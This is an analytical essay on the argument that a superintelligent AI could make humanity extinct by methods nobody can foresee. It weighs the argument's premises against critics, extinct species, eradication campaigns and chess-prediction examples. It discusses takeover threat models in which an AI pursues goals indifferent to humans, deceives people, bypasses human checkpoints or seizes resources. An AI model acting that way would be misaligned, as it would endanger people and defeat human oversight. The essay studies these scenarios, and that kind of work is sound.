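# Extinction by a method we cannot foresee: the argument about superintelligence and its critics

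## The argument and what it assumes

The argument from unforeseeable methods is part of the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Its defenders hold that a machine far more capable than humans could kill everyone by means that nobody can now describe, so the lack of a description is no reason to feel safe. They usually compare humans to the animal species that humans hunted or crowded out, which could not have described what was happening to them. No such machine exists yet, and researchers disagree about whether and when one will.

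The physicist Max Tegmark gives a short version of the argument in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an essay for TIME. Humans drove the West African black rhinoceros extinct, he writes, because they were cleverer than the animal and had other plans for its habitat and horn, not because they hated it. He argues that a machine could do the same to people. Tegmark suggests one way this might happen, the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere to keep metal from corroding, but calls it much less likely than "a banal side effect" that people could predict no better than the rhinos could. The oxygen scheme is only an illustration, so showing that it would fail would not weaken his argument.

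Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, also argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that the outcome is easier to predict than the route to it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book sorts predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". They consider it a hard call to say how a superhuman AI would defeat humanity but an easy call to say that it would, just as anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without predicting its moves. Writers on AI call being confident about the result but unsure of the moves Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

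The argument has since reached the general press. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary by a professor, responded with five scenarios. The first, headed "We'll never know", is the unforeseeable method. The professor finds it an irritating catch-22 because only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, and compares asking a human to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from the same month, mostly lists routes people can already name, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who says of the speed at which models improve that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". His remark supports the idea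 that machines may surpass people, but it doesn't address how anyone would die.

### The five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion that comes in two strengths.

1. Gap: a machine may become far better than humans at finding means to ends.
2. Foresight: such a machine has options that humans cannot list.
3. Lethality: some of those options would kill everyone.
4. Motive: the machine takes one of them, on purpose or as a side effect of something else.
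5. Conclusion: in the weak form, the lack of a scenario that anyone can describe does not show that humans are safe; in the strong form, extinction is likely.

The machine is usually a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Tegmark defines it more loosely as "general intelligence far beyond human level" and traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good also gave the best-known reason to expect step 1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could then do the same.

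A capability gap is the difference between two parties in their ability to find and carry out means to their ends. It is broader than a difference in intelligence, because a plan that nobody can carry out gives its author no advantage. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only thinking. The professor in CNA makes this point against another of the five scenarios, in which a machine turns the planet into paperclips. He objects that the scenario confuses intelligence with power, since even the very intelligent have to get past planning permissions, courts and protesters. Step 3 considers whether the objection holds against a machine that could evade or deceive all three, but the objection does show that superintelligence does not by definition imply a capability gap.

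A gap does not have to come from deeper thought, either. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a machine on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, since it could copy itself almost at once, think much faster and work without a break. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a Cold Takes essay by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, describes the usual story about plans beyond human imagination but also argues that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. If that is right, step 1 becomes easier to accept but step 2 somewhat harder, because a large crowd of human-level minds would presumably make the kind of plans that humans make, and humans would have a fair chance of listing them.

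Extinction means the death of every human being. The debate often uses the word "doom", which Axios points out means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. An attack that wrecked the world's power grids might starve most people and end industrial society for good, but still leave survivors in places that never depended on the grid. Step 3 requires a method that leaves no survivors, so evidence for a milder outcome does not establish it. Even summaries of the argument confuse the two outcomes. AI Frontiers first describes the book's easy call as a loss of control grave enough to threaten humanity's survival, and later as everyone dying.

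### What each conclusion needs

Step 2, our inability to foresee the method, limits how much reassurance we can take from studying the methods we can list. It does not itself make extinction more likely, since a method is just as deadly whether or not people could have listed it. Suppose a sceptic examines engineered pandemics, nuclear war and sabotage of the food supply, and finds that some people would survive each of them. That finding is useful, but it covers only the methods on the list, so how reassuring it is depends on how many of the methods available to the machine are on that list.

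The weak conclusion requires little more than this. A householder who cannot think how a burglar would get in has not shown that the house is secure, but he has no evidence of a burglar either. Similarly, the weak conclusion removes one ground for confidence but does not establish how likely extinction is. A person could accept it and still think extinction very improbable, say because every method, listed or not, would have to reach eight billion people scattered over the planet.

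Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI safety, gives noughts and crosses as the limiting case. A perfect player, however clever at other things, can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the human can see every possible move. Superior ability produces options that humans cannot list only if the domain is rich, meaning that it has too many possible moves and interactions for an observer to list. The entry adds that the physical and social world is such a domain and that every computer sits inside it, so a machine confined to the board might still win by paying a bystander to punch its opponent. The entry also concedes that a machine less competent than people can still surprise them by searching where they seldom look, so surprise alone is poor evidence that a machine is more capable.

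For the strong conclusion the other premises have to bear real weight, and one can write the dependence down:

P(extinction by the machine) = P(gap) × P(a lethal option within reach, given the gap) × P(the machine takes it, given both)

Foresight has no factor of its own because the lethal option may be one that people have listed or one that they have not. Someone who assigns 0.7 to each of the first two factors and 1 to the third gets 0.49, just short of "likely". The figures are invented, but they show how moderate doubts about just two premises can make the conclusion less than likely. A defender of the strong form therefore has to be nearly sure of each premise.

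Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" and says the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources. The site adds that the book's title does not claim complete certainty. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a fuller statement of the institute's position, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops AI smarter than humans this decade.

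Many of the other people who worry in public hold views between the two conclusions. Axios reports estimates of a catastrophic outcome of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls such numbers gut feelings, and averaging them would be misleading because the speakers do not all mean extinction by "doom". A one in ten chance of extinction would be alarming without making extinction likely, and it is a much stronger claim than the weak conclusion, which does not specify a probability.

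### The motive, granted for the sake of argument

Defenders of step 4 do not assume that the machine would hate anyone. Tegmark reasons that almost any open-ended goal gives a system cause to preserve itself and gather resources, and humans live among those resources. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the account by AI Frontiers, compare people's treatment of orangutans: most humans wish the animals well but clear their forests anyway because they want the land. The two also argue that training shapes a machine's drives only indirectly, so the narrow set of drives compatible with human flourishing is very unlikely to emerge by luck. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an indifferent AI puts the world's resources to its own uses, "we tend to die as a side effect". People could also supply the motive by turning a powerful system into a weapon. All of this is disputed. In *The Case for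 AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) lists the difficulty of alignment, or giving a machine goals that agree with human interests, among the open questions. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a machine might have many ways to kill people but no reason to use them. That dispute depends on evidence about training, which has little to do with whether people can foresee a machine's methods, so it is best to grant step 4 throughout and examine what the other premises establish.

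The side-effect version of the motive changes what one would have to foresee. People who ask "how would it kill us?" tend to look for a weapon. But a machine that kills as a by-product of some project has not chosen a weapon, so to foresee the deaths, one would have to foresee the project.

### Three ways to be incomprehensible

"A method we cannot foresee" can mean three things, which a single example can distinguish. *Strong uncontainability*, an essay on the same theme as Arbital's entry, uses the example of a tenth-century person who wants to cool a house.

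An unforeseen method is one that people did not think of in advance but would understand if told. For example, a homeowner may never have thought of diverting a stream through the living room, but sees at once why it would help when a neighbour suggests it.

An unrecognisable method is one that people would not expect to work even if they saw the full plan, because it relies on facts they don't know. For example, someone who doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a motor could study the exact blueprint of an air conditioner and see no reason why it should cool anything. The blueprint would make sense once he learned those facts.

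People could not understand an inexplicable method even after seeing it work and having it explained. The essay's example is a chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner. The chimpanzee can feel the cold air, but nobody could make it understand where the cold comes from.

Writers who use the argument rarely say which of these they mean, and they do not all mean the same one. Tegmark's banal side effect is merely unforeseen, since a human victim could presumably follow the explanation, even if a rhino could not have understood any of it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and propose an unrecognisable method. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book by the blogger Quirk, quotes their guess that the attack would come through "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". The example of the dog that cannot imagine thermonuclear war belongs in the same category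 as the chimpanzee example.

These versions need different amounts of support. Unforeseen methods occur whenever someone loses a game or a lawsuit to a better opponent. An unrecognisable method requires important facts about the world that humans have not yet found, and an inexplicable one requires a limit on what humans can understand at all. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether such a limit exists. Step 3 needs only an unforeseen method, even one that a person could understand in five minutes once it was explained. A critic who doubts that a machine will ever use undiscovered physics as a weapon has therefore answered only the more ambitious versions.

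### Two arguments that resemble it

Some writers do name the weapon. CNA mentions that in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a superintelligence releases a bioweapon. Specialists can examine who would make the pathogen, how it would spread and whom it might not reach. Governments and companies can also prepare. Axios cites a report by the research organisation RAND with nine strategies to keep bad actors from making bioweapons with AI. When the method is unnamed, there is nothing comparable to examine or guard against, so critics complain that nobody could ever test the claim.

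CNA's professor ranks his scenarios from vaguest to most precise and thinks the more precise ones are more probable. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because "some method kills everyone" is true whenever a bioweapon kills everyone and so must be at least as probable. His ranking makes sense only if the first scenario is limited to methods nobody has thought of. On that reading, a defender of the strong conclusion would have to show why those methods deserve more weight than he gives them.

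The argument also differs from the complaint that nobody understands how modern AI systems work inside. Engineers use an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until a system's outputs are good; they do not write the system line by line. The book, in a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, says that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". The resulting systems are opaque, but opacity does not make a system powerful. A small network trained to read handwritten digits is opaque too. Nor does a system have to be opaque to outplay its makers. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, wrote its program themselves but could not predict its exact moves. As Arbital observes, anyone who could do that could have played at least as well as Deep Blue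 did. Opacity matters mainly for step 4, because people who cannot read a machine's goals cannot check them. Perfect insight into the machine's workings might expose a lethal plan in time to stop it, but would not give people a list of everything the machine could do.

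## Species that humans drove to extinction

Tegmark's comparison can be checked because people recorded the decline of his rhinoceros, the West African (or western) black rhinoceros. It was one of four subspecies of black rhinoceros, and the other three survive. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) declared it extinct in 2011, according to Save the Rhino's *Western black rhino declared extinct in 2011*. Specialists had recommended the change in 2006, but the IUCN waits five years in case an animal turns up.

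Hunters seeking horn had nearly wiped out the western black rhino once before, around 1930. *Probable extinction of the western black rhino, Diceros bicornis longipes* (Lagrot, Lagrot and Bour, 2007) describes a quick but partial recovery after the French colonial administration introduced protection, but the recovery did not last. Scientific American's *How the Western Black Rhino Went Extinct* reports 110 animals in Cameroon and 25 in Chad in 1980, but only about ten in total by 1997, six of them living alone with little hope of finding a mate. In 2006, teams led by Lagrot and colleagues patrolled more than 2,500 kilometres of northern Cameroon and found no reliable sign of a rhino. They also discovered that an estimate of about 30 survivors, made two years earlier, was based on footprints that trackers had faked to keep their jobs.

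### What the horn was for

In the Guardian in July 2023, Tegmark said the rhinos would never have guessed that some people expected ground-up horn to improve their sex lives. This account of why people wanted the horn is mostly wrong. Traditional Chinese medicine used it against fever and infection, and Scientific American's *The Hard Truth about the Rhino Horn “Aphrodisiac” Market* quotes specialists who call the aphrodisiac use a myth of the Western media. Nowell (2012), in *Assessment of Rhino Horn as a Traditional Medicine*, cites a Vietnamese medical text that mentions this use, but as a recent one. Some Vietnamese buyers may have picked up the idea from foreign reports.

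Much of the horn became dagger handles. Men in Yemen prize a curved dagger called the jambiya. In the 1970s, an oil boom in Saudi Arabia brought money to Yemen, and many men could now afford a jambiya with a rhino-horn handle. Vigne and Martin (2013), in *Increasing rhino awareness in Yemen and a decline in rhino horn trade*, blame Yemeni demand for nearly wiping out the black rhino by the early 1990s. Carvers sold the leftover shavings to China for medicine. North Yemen at one point took more than half of the horn on the world market each year, according to *North Yemen now takes one half of all rhino horn*. Scientific American, however, ranks medicine as the main use of the horn and daggers second. Vigne and Martin studied the Yemeni market at first hand from the 1980s, so their account probably deserves more weight for those years, but neither source separates the horn of the western subspecies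 from the rest.

The true story suits Tegmark's purpose better than the false one. A zoologist in Cameroon in 1965 would have had trouble predicting that the price of oil would help to wipe out the local rhinos, and the rhinos could not have predicted it at all. But only the demand was unforeseeable. People killed the rhinos with guns and snares, and an animal can treat an armed man as dangerous without knowing about the dagger trade. The rhinoceros is therefore a good example of victims who could not have known why they were dying, but a weaker example of victims who could not have known how.

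### How many species humans have exterminated

Tegmark made a much larger claim to the Swedish broadcaster SVT in 2023. The Gleaner's *Expert says that AI could wipe out the human race* (2023) quotes him as saying that humans have already exterminated "about half of the other species on earth". If that were true, humans would have exterminated as many species as are alive today.

The documented count is far lower. The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 plant and animal species that went extinct over the past 500 years, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. *Are we witnessing Earth's sixth mass extinction* reports that they drew on data for nearly two million species, so the documented loss is about one species in 2,000.

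That figure is certainly too low. Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth* (2025) points out that the IUCN has formally assessed only about 7.5 per cent of known species, and a count that starts 500 years ago leaves out everything people exterminated earlier. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* reports that less than 1 per cent of the assessed species are extinct in the wild. For birds, which have been studied more closely than most groups, *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates a loss of about 12 per cent of species since the late Ice Age, including those that died out without leaving a known trace. That is still far from half. Tegmark may have been thinking of individual animals, since a species can lose most of its members and survive. The total mass of wild mammals has fallen about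 sixfold under human influence, by the estimate of Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018).

He explained the losses by saying, "Because we were smarter, they had no control." The causes that Saban and Wiens found fit this explanation only loosely. Most of the 912 extinctions happened on islands, often because of invasive species. Sailors and settlers brought rats, pigs and goats to places such as Hawaii, where the native species had evolved without them. The rats did much of the killing, and they didn't need unusual intelligence to do it. This kind of attack was new to the native birds, so it illustrates an unforeseen method better than the rhinoceros example does.

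### Four well-studied cases

The moa were flightless birds of New Zealand, the largest of them taller than a man. In *Rapid Extinction of the Moas*, Holdaway and Jacomb (2000) modelled the birds' numbers under hunting and habitat loss by tracking how many females of each age survived and bred. They compared the result with radiocarbon dates from early settlements that contain no moa bones. Both indicated that moa were extinct less than 100 years after Polynesians settled the country around 1300. In *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, Holdaway and colleagues (2014) concluded that New Zealand's human population did not exceed 2,000 before the birds disappeared from the habitable areas of the eastern South Island.

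A small group can therefore exterminate large animals over a wide area without meaning to. Intelligence enabled the settlers to cross the ocean, use fire and make hunting gear. Moa took years to mature, so even a few hunters could kill adults faster than the birds could replace them. A predator that lives on one kind of prey usually declines along with it, which gives the prey a chance to recover. But the settlers could also eat fish and seals, so they could keep killing the last moa whenever they met one.

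Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, was extinct by 1768, 27 years after its discovery. The naturalist Georg Steller described it in 1741, when Vitus Bering's expedition was shipwrecked in the North Pacific. Fur hunters who stopped at the islands where it lived killed the animals for meat and wasted much of it. Turvey and Risley (2006), in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, calculate that the hunters killed more than seven times as many as the population could sustain.

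The hunters had come for sea otter fur. Otters eat sea urchins, urchins eat kelp, and the sea cows lived on kelp. In *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, Estes, Burdin and Doak (2016) argue that the loss of the otters would probably have starved the sea cows even if nobody had harpooned one. Turvey and Risley think this played little part. If Estes and colleagues are right, hunters could have exterminated a species without touching it, and without knowing enough ecology to foresee the result. That would closely match the "banal side effect" in Tegmark's essay.

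Human numbers and technology mattered more in the extinction of the passenger pigeon. Billions of the birds lived in North America in the early nineteenth century. By 1880 the United States had about 50 million people, and hunters could use the telegraph to learn where the birds were nesting and the railways to ship carcasses to city markets. Settlers were also clearing the forests where the birds fed. The last known passenger pigeon died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Few of the hunters wanted the species gone, since they made their living from it, and people who considered the danger could badly misjudge it. In 1857 an Ohio senate committee reported that the pigeon was so prolific that it needed no protection.

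The fourth case is still in dispute. Over roughly the past 50,000 years, most of the world's largest land mammals disappeared, including the mammoths and giant ground sloths. The climate changed during the same period, so researchers have long argued over whether people or climate change killed the animals. Svenning and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* and firmly attribute the losses to people. They report that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eater weighing a tonne or more have survived, and that earlier climate changes had not disproportionately affected large animals. Others disagree, at least for particular regions. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) compared North American radiocarbon records of people and large mammals with the climate record, and found that the animals' decline tracked the climate and not the growth of the human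 population.

If Svenning and colleagues are right, people with stone tools wiped out most of the largest animals on several continents, too slowly for any hunter to notice the trend. That would be good evidence that a species can exterminate others without understanding what it is doing. It would be weaker evidence that a gap in intelligence causes extinctions, because the same gap existed in Africa, where more of the large animals survived than elsewhere. Much of the difference seems to come from how well the prey was adapted to humans. Africa's large animals had evolved alongside human hunters for a very long time, and more of them may have survived because they had learned to fear people.

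### Animals that people tried to remove

All of these extinctions were unintended. When people set out to remove a species on purpose, they have often failed.

The best-known failure is the Australian "emu war". In November 1932 the army sent a few soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds to Western Australia, where some 20,000 emus were damaging the wheat. The birds scattered into small groups and outran the soldiers. When the operation ended in December, the officer in charge claimed 986 kills, at about ten rounds per bird. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, uses the episode in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) to argue that far greater intelligence, even with machine guns, does not guarantee victory.

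The army's failure against the emus is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows little about what people could have done with more effort or what they did elsewhere by accident. The government committed very little to the operation and wanted to save a harvest, not to exterminate a species. When it later paid bounties instead, hunters claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934. Emus also lived on Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island until the nineteenth century, when settlers and sealers hunted them for food and none survived.

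Rats and mosquitoes are better examples, because people have tried hard to get rid of both. A campaign in the Americas after the Second World War cleared the yellow-fever mosquito from 18 countries by 1962, but the insect returned once governments relaxed their control efforts. Rats live almost everywhere people do, but eradication usually works on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* counts 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands, with a success rate of 88 per cent. One of the largest took place on South Georgia in the South Atlantic, where helicopters dropped poisoned bait over about 1,000 square kilometres between 2011 and 2015. It cost about £10 million, and surveyors found no rats in 2018.

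Rats are cautious about new food and avoid anything that makes them ill soon after they eat it. The poison in the bait stops their blood from clotting and takes several days to kill, so a rat that has eaten it feels nothing wrong at first, and the other rats don't learn from its death to avoid the bait. The killing succeeded partly because people planned it around what the rats could not work out. This supports the argument more directly than any of the extinct species in this section. But the rats were eliminated only from an island they could not easily reach again, and the brown rat as a species has never been in danger.

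People have very rarely eradicated anything worldwide on purpose, and the successes have been against diseases. Eradicating smallpox took an intensified ten-year campaign, from 1967 to 1977, that cost about 300 million dollars. It helped that the virus infects only humans and that a good vaccine had existed since 1796. Veterinary services eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease, by 2011 after decades of vaccination. The campaign against polio began in 1988, missed its original target of 2000, and is still running after tens of billions of dollars in spending. Each of these campaigns took a decade or more, even though people are vastly more intelligent than viruses.

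People can easily exterminate large animals that breed slowly and live in one place, even without meaning to, but have trouble deliberately exterminating small animals that breed fast and live everywhere. Humans breed as slowly as rhinos but are about as widespread as rats.

### Does intelligence explain extinctions?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, attacked the comparison directly in the magazine Noema in 2023. They reject the idea that cleverer species naturally exterminate less clever ones. Plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. Researchers believe this contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Fungi, which have no brains, provide a more recent example. A fungal skin disease, which people spread by moving amphibians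 around the world, has contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species and the presumed extinction of 90, according to Scheele and colleagues (2019).

Past extinctions, Richards and colleagues continue, mostly followed changes in the environment, and when one species caused the loss of another it did so in one of three ways. It competed for resources, it hunted or over-consumed the other species, or it altered the climate or the other's ecological niche until the other could not live there. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands:

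- Competition. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so it has no reason to compete with them. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres all ran without human labour.
- Hunting. AI has no means of hunting people physically. It could kill large numbers if someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to do.
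- Climate. The emissions of AI are small beside those of industry as a whole, and people decide how many data centres to build.

They add that a superintelligence would see how much it depended on people and want to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Each step towards a fully automated economy would also be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

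Tegmark's argument requires only that a large enough advantage in intelligence can be sufficient for extermination, given goals that conflict with the victim's survival. The argument about plants and fungi shows that such an advantage isn't necessary, which doesn't refute him. In most pairs of species the difference in intelligence has been too small to outweigh size, speed or venom, so the history of life contains few tests of what a very large difference does. Humans are the one clear test, and in the past 50,000 years they have exterminated many species. The Devonian plants also give some support to the side that Richards and colleagues oppose, because the plants killed as a by-product of growing, without hostility, and nothing that died could have understood why.

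The argument from dependence is stronger, but it holds only until the economy is fully automated, whether that takes 15 years or 150. Richards and colleagues say that AI depends on people "for now" and allow that a superintelligence with a fully automated economy might find people superfluous. Companies and armies have good reasons to automate, because those that do so gain on their rivals. Horses lost the protection of being needed when engines took over their work. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities could not run without them, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses survived largely because people like them, rather than because people still needed them.

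Checkpoints would help if people recognised them and acted. People are less certain to do so against a machine that deceives them or pays some of them to do its work. Richards and colleagues consider manipulation, but recommend dealing with the kinds that AI systems and scammers already practise, since guessing at a superintelligence's tactics doesn't lead to a concrete defence. That is sensible advice about where to spend money, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

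Showing that AI fits none of the three familiar ways of causing extinction cannot rule out an unforeseen method, which would be missing from any list of past ones. The third way, changing a species' niche, could be read broadly enough to cover almost anything, including Tegmark's removal of oxygen from the air, but then the list would exclude little. That leaves the claim that AI cannot do such things yet, which defenders of the argument accept.

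### Gorillas and accumulated culture

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of gorillas, which still exist, to describe what he calls the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no say in their own future. Russell asks whether people can keep control in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. A guest interviewed in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the same comparison using a zoo, where humans keep the tigers in cages.

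Gorillas and tigers are better evidence for a loss of control than for extinction. Both are endangered and survive largely because some people want them to. Mountain gorilla numbers have increased in recent decades, thanks to guards and vets. The western black rhino was also protected in the 1930s and recovered for a time, but it later lost that protection. An animal in this position may do quite well or very badly, depending on what the stronger party happens to value. Russell's comparison is a firmer basis for the argument than Tegmark's because Russell claims less.

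A deeper objection is that neither comparison measures intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the planet because they learn from one another and pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with skills no individual could have invented. People without that inheritance do poorly. Henrich's examples include the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate the fern nardoo, as the local Aboriginal people did, but didn't know the full method of preparing it, and they wasted away even though they had plenty to eat.

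The extinctions fit this account well. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand had much the same brains as people who lived 100,000 years earlier, but they also had sailing canoes and knew how to navigate them. The men who wiped out the passenger pigeon were no cleverer than the Polynesians, but they had the telegraph. Since brains hardly changed while the power to exterminate grew enormously, individual brainpower cannot account for that growth. A single brilliant machine might therefore struggle as Burke and Wills did in the desert, rather than dominate us as humans dominate rhinos.

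The objection is right about humans, but machines can also accumulate knowledge, in some respects more easily. Developers train today's language models on a large part of what people have written down, so the models start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. When one copy of a system learns something that changes its weights, engineers can give the new weights to every other copy in the time it takes to transfer a file, whereas humans need years of schooling to pass on what they know. A capability gap can therefore come from shared knowledge as well as individual brilliance.

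Still, Henrich's account makes the rhinos a poor stand-in for humanity as a whole, because a superintelligence would face a civilisation with accumulated knowledge, which the rhinos lacked. Some of that knowledge has never been written down, such as how an experienced technician gets unreliable equipment to work. A good deal of human power also lies in factories and institutions that a superintelligence would have to take over or rebuild.

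### What the comparison supports

The comparison shows that victims need not understand what is killing them. The rats on South Georgia could not connect the bait with the deaths, and the sea cows, if Estes and colleagues are right, were endangered by the trade in another animal's fur. It also shows that exterminators need not intend the result or even notice it. Both points support step 2 and the side-effect version of step 4.

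How often domination leads to extinction is much harder to infer from animals, because the answer depends on which animals one counts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the species the IUCN has assessed are extinct, which would suggest that a dominated species usually survives, at least for a few centuries. But of the 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more, 46 are extinct. Defenders of the argument tend to choose extinct species as examples, and a critic could as easily choose city pigeons, but neither choice gives a probability of human extinction.

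Unlike the animals in these cases, humans can also discuss the danger before it arrives. Rhinos depended on people to oppose poaching and press for a ban on the dagger trade. The conquest of one human society by another is a closer comparison in this respect, because both sides could reason. People are also building the machines, and can still decide what to build and how much control to give up. Rhinos and the ancestors of gorillas had no such control over the emergence of humans. People therefore have a chance to act before any gap opens, provided they judge the danger correctly. The Ohio senators of 1857 could reason about the passenger pigeon and had decades in which to protect it, but they misjudged the danger.

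## Predicting the outcome without predicting the method

People usually judge a danger in advance by asking how the harm would come about. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the chess engine Stockfish suggests that this question is unnecessary when the opponent is much stronger, because the result may be clear even when the moves are not. The idea goes back to a science fiction writer's failed attempt at a story.

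### Vinge's unwritten story

In the early 1960s Vernor Vinge planned a story about a machine that amplifies a man's intelligence, after some experiments on chimpanzees. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that his younger sister thought the plot sounded dull apart from the chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee story first and leave the "important" one, with a human hero, for later. *Analog* published the first story, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1966. Olson, in *Singularity*, a review of Vinge's career, notes that the chimpanzee's intelligence is raised only to human level and that it mostly wants to read.

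Vinge never wrote the important story, but he once tried something similar. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the rejection letter from John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily make a character richer or stronger than himself, but has to think of every clever thing the character does. Detective writers get round this by choosing the solution first and taking months over what the detective works out in seconds. The detective then looks quicker than the author, but never has an idea that the author could not have had.

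Vinge later turned Campbell's objection into a claim about the real future. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he says he first used the word "singularity" for this idea on a panel at a 1982 AI conference. He told the audience that whatever followed the creation of superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible", and compared it to a black hole, from which very little information escapes.

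Vinge's principle is the narrower claim that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. Anyone who could predict all of a better chess player's moves could play just as well, which is why Deep Blue's engineers could not predict exactly how it would play.

This argument rules out only complete prediction. A beginner can safely predict that a grandmaster's next move will not allow an immediate checkmate. The argument also assumes that the predictor has no help. Anyone can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it on a laptop, but then the copy supplies the skill. People might likewise forecast what one powerful machine will do with the help of another, if they had one that was good enough and could trust its answers.

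### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky uses an imaginary chess game to show how someone can be confident of the result without knowing the moves. Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to every legal move. You don't need much skill for your forecasts to be well calibrated. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5 per cent, the moves you gave 5 per cent will happen 5 per cent of the time.

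Suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If you thought Deep Blue had a 5 per cent chance of playing a move, RandomBlue plays it 5 per cent of the time. Your forecasts for the two players' next moves are identical in every position. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue sometimes plays moves you considered poor, while you always play the best move you can see.

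Suppose, to simplify, that each position offers two sensible moves, A and B, and that Deep Blue always works out which is better and plays it. If you are 70 per cent sure that A is better, you expect Deep Blue to play A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. RandomBlue plays A and B with those same probabilities regardless of which is better, so it plays the better move with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Over 40 such positions, Deep Blue plays the better move every time, while RandomBlue's chance of doing so is 0.58 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 3 billion.

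The difference depends on your limited computing power. The rules and the position already determine which move is better, but you can't follow every line of play to its end. If you could, you would assign the right move a probability of 100 per cent, RandomBlue would always play it, and the two players would be indistinguishable. Arbital calls this limitation a lack of logical omniscience. Because of it, your belief about who will win comes from knowing that Deep Blue selects its moves to win and is good at it, not from adding up your move forecasts.

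The same example explains why a surprising move can be good or bad news. Suppose your opponent plays B. If the opponent is Deep Blue, B must be the better move, so Deep Blue has seen something you missed and your position is worse than you thought. If it is RandomBlue, there is still a 70 per cent chance that B is a mistake, and your prospects have improved. Similarly, when an opponent gives up a queen for no visible reason, chess players worry if the opponent is a world champion and relax if it is a beginner. People facing an unfamiliar machine may not know which kind of opponent it is.

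You can be confident about who will win a chess game even if you can't predict the moves. Suppose Deep Blue makes 40 moves in a game, and you gave each of them a probability of 0.3 just before seeing it. The probability you gave the whole sequence is 0.3 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. You could still have been 99 per cent sure that Deep Blue would win, because that forecast covers every game it could win, and there are an enormous number of them.

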